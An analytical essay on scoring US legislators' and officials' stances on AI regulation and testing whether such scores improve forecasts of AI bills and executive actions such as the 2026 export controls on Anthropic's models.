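One was Dave Min of California. Earlier in the year, he had told a roundtable that without serious attention to AI's challenges, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." After Mathur's email, he sent a statement in which he praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs.

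There is a good case for accepting such corrections, because members know their own views and one dramatic remark may not represent them. "Critical" is also a crude label for someone who likes the technology and wants rules for it.

But the objections were lopsided. Of the roughly 80 Republicans in the positive group, none asked for a milder label, and the only Republican request came from a staffer whose boss wanted to move from mixed to very positive. If the objections had only corrected random coding mistakes, some of those 80 Republicans should have objected to being labelled positive. Only one Democrat objected to that label, but this is weaker evidence because at most 20 Democrats had been given it.

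Democrats had reasons to avoid the label "critical" whatever they believed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry was putting a "tremendous amount of money" into the elections. The messages also came from communications staff, whose job is to manage how members appear. Mathur interpreted the messages as discomfort with seeming fully anti-AI. That is plausible, but a label such as "wants more safeguards" might have drawn fewer complaints.

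A reply should change the original score if it identifies an error under the coding rules, such as a misattributed quote or a bill the coder missed. Otherwise, it is better to treat the reply as a new statement, with its own date and audience, and to publish results with and without the reply. The main finding here holds either way, since about 68% of the Democrats were critical before the changes, still far above the Republican share.

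Governments object to descriptions of their policy too. In a note on the June 2026 order, the law firm King & Spalding quotes a social media post in which the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A tracker that lowered its obligation score in response would have become less accurate within days, when the export controls arrived.

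### Asking legislators directly

A survey can measure positions without using public text. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to answer questions about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states took part.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
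| Prefer less formal oversight | 33% | 53% |
| Prefer industry self-regulation | 0% | 8% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |

The parties were close on general concern but far apart on obligation. This supports scoring concern and obligation separately, and fits the explanation that Mathur found a sharp split because her rules focused on regulation. The police question shows that concern can also become partisan when the subject is more specific.

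The survey included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The six-point gap in concern has a 95% interval from about 10 points higher among Republicans to 22 points higher among Democrats, so the survey doesn't show that the parties were equally concerned. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is much stronger evidence of a difference, with an interval of about 12 to 46 points. However, fewer than 2% of those invited replied, and the survey predates ChatGPT and its questions were about AI in general. It would be most useful here as a model for a new survey, whose answers researchers could compare with scores of the same legislators' speeches.

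Votes provide another check, because legislators who agree about a problem may still vote against a stricter remedy. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Illinois bill that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed with bipartisan support. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

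Votes can also be misleading. In 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state AI regulation for ten years. Based on Mathur's categories, most Republican senators would have been expected to support it, but she writes that so many people had condemned it that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice. A single vote under such pressure, like a single remark at a roundtable, is weak evidence of a senator's general view of AI rules.

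### A voluntary order and a compulsory licence

The order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework, but ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter required a licence before any export or domestic transfer of the Mythos and Fable models. On the sample obligation scale, the order's framework scores 30 and a licence scores 100, although this licence applied to one company's models and to foreign users.

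Strictly, the letter did not contradict the order. The order says that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, which leaves open licensing under other laws. Its closing provisions preserve the authority that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department relied on existing export-control powers. Nobody could have used those provisions as a warning, though, because they are standard in executive orders. A program that removes boilerplate would delete them, usually with good reason.

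Reading export law carefully would not have helped much either. The letter treated remote access to a model as something Commerce could control, but the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a pending bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce this power, which suggests that legislators thought Commerce lacked it. Egan contrasts the letter with the department's May 2025 statement, which attacked Biden's AI export rule as a threat to innovation.

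A forecaster relying on the June order would have been badly wrong about June 12 but roughly right about the general policy, since both the August framework and the September Accord were voluntary. The order predicted the rules officials planned better than their response in an emergency. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, the letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Scoring earlier documents could not have predicted that warning.

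### Was there a warning before April 2026?

The last major White House text before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was a set of recommendations to Congress, dated March 20, 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) says frontier risks were "not a major focus" of the document. In one section, the White House called for agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand and plan for potential national security concerns (DLA Piper, 2026). It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI (Reason, 2026).

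These passages would have scored as mildly concerned, with no increase in obligation. CSET found the document's treatment of frontier risk consistent with the administration's earlier positions, so even an expert who read it closely had no reason to expect a change within weeks.

A forecaster could reasonably have concluded from the texts that security officials would take the lead if a model proved dangerous. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended testing frontier models for national security risks, and the March document again treated frontier AI as a security matter. But it is easy to find the right passage in hindsight, so a fair test would check how often recommendations like the plan's led to binding action.

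Warnings became clearer in May, mostly in the press. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Trump then postponed the order about three hours before he was due to sign it. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) described a White House divided between officials who took frontier risk seriously and others who saw the order as unwanted regulation.

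Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of the administration's policy, but the export controls proved them wrong 17 days later. They also warned that without an orderly process, the government would improvise when a threat arrived and probably overreach. That forecast was better than a stance score could have given, because they considered what officials would do under pressure as well as what they had written.

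Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a June 6 memorandum, issued between the order and the controls, let the government end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. This showed some willingness to put pressure on companies, but only on those that sell to the government.

### Forecasting which bills will pass

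A forecaster can estimate a bill's chances by starting from a base rate, the share of similar bills that became law. Le and colleagues scanned 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 and used their titles to identify 558 about AI. Of those, 14 (2.5%) became law. State legislatures have passed a larger share.

| Group of bills | Share enacted |
|---|---|
| AI bills in Congress since 2015 (Le and colleagues) | 2.5% |
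| State AI bills in 2025 (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa) | about 10% |
| State AI bills on "responsible governance" (Brookings) | 38.6% |

*More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) is the source of the 2025 state figure of roughly 100 laws from more than 1,000 bills. Brookings counted 114 "responsible governance" bills, most of which deal with how government runs its own operations, so few legislators have a strong reason to oppose them. The base rate for a frontier safety bill therefore depends a good deal on which other bills we consider similar.

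The federal figure of 2.5% probably understates how often Congress legislates on AI. Most of its AI provisions have become law inside the annual defence acts, and a search of titles would miss them. The figure is a sensible starting point for estimating whether a particular bill will pass, but it is too low for estimating whether the bill's testing rules will become law in some form.

Le and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict whether bills pass. They used 99 bills with known outcomes, 38 adopted and 61 failed, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on adopted bills and its accuracy on failed bills. Guessing scores 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill came from the US Congress scored 0.86. A language model given the bill's text scored lower, at 0.80, even though its prompt included the federal enactment rate. It scored 0.89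 when it was also given a list of earlier events.

The last result suggests that context helps, but part of the gain may not be real. Le and colleagues took the events from published analyses, many of which appeared after the bill's date. Analysts who know that a bill has passed are more likely to mention events that helped it pass. The models may also have learned outcomes in training. GPT-3.5's training data supposedly ended in September 2021, but its answers to four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards included details that suggested the data covered those events. Another setup, in which several AI agents discussed each bill, scored 0.96, but 64% of the bills predated the training of its models.

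Even a method with a true balanced accuracy of 0.89 would be wrong about most of the bills it expected Congress to pass. If it were right about 89% of enacted bills and 89% of failed ones, then among the 558 federal bills it would correctly pick about 12 of the 14 that passed, but it would also pick about 60 that failed. Only about one in six of its picks would become law. The real figure would probably be lower, because much of the success on the 99 bills may have come from distinguishing federal bills from others, which doesn't help when every bill is federal.

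Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, looked for what separates successful bills from the rest. They analysed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026 and divided passage into two steps:

P(enacted) = P(floor vote) × P(enacted, given a floor vote).

Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while alignment between the parties was decisive for enactment. The same study found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. If a quarter of bills reach the floor and 40% of those pass, the overall rate is 10%. A bill that never leaves committee can't pass, however enthusiastic the speeches about it are.

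### What a stance series could add

A series of scores would be useful if it predicted outcomes better than the base rate does. Suppose the average concern score in Congress rises before 60% of the AI bills that pass and before 20% of those that fail. A rise is then three times as common before a bill passes, so after a rise the odds of passing are 3 to 39, or about 7%, compared with the base rate of 1 to 39, or 2.5%. The prediction is better, but the bill would still very probably fail.

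Khan and colleagues' result suggests that the gap between the parties' scores would predict better than the average score. Two parties that both score 50 on a testing requirement have the same average as two that score 90 and 10, but the first pair is much more likely to agree on a bill. The scores should also be for the specific measure, because the Illinois votes and the legislator survey both suggest that legislators can agree about risk but disagree about rules.

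Executive action is harder to forecast because there is no obvious base rate for something like the June export controls. A stance series could be most useful here, but the scores and the later action may share a cause. For example, the arrival of a model with dangerous hacking ability could have caused both the worried language of the June 2 order and the controls that followed. If so, the scores would have added little for a forecaster who already knew about the model. A fair test should therefore compare forecasts made with and without the series, giving both forecasters the same news about models.

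To test whether the scores help predict later events, a researcher can write questions about those events in advance, with deadlines and clear rules for deciding the answers. Each question gets one probability based only on base rates and news, and another that also uses the scores. The researcher saves both probabilities, the documents and the version of the scoring model before the outcome is known.

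Several pending decisions would make good questions. Tech Policy Press describes two bills before Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of serious incidents. Either bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, so a question about it should specify whether a reintroduced version counts. Other possible questions are whether the White House will publish its testing framework by a given date and whether Commerce will require a licence for another company's model.

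Someone other than the person scoring stances should record the outcomes, and they should search widely. Digital Policy Alert lists the June controls under international trade in *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), so a search limited to AI safety rules could miss the strictest action of the year.

The Brier score is a standard way to compare the two sets of forecasts. For N questions, it is

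(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose two of 20 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event 10% scores 0.09. One who used the series to give four events 30%, including the two that happened, and the other 16 events 5%, scores 0.06, a third better.

But if one of the two events had been among those at 5%, the second forecaster's score would be 0.085, and most of the advantage would disappear. Twenty questions are too few to judge a series, and federal frontier policy may not supply many more in a year. State legislatures, with over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, could provide enough outcomes to test whether stance scores improve on base rates. If they don't, forecasters would have little reason to use the method for federal policy, though success with state bills would not guarantee that it could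 predict a president's orders.
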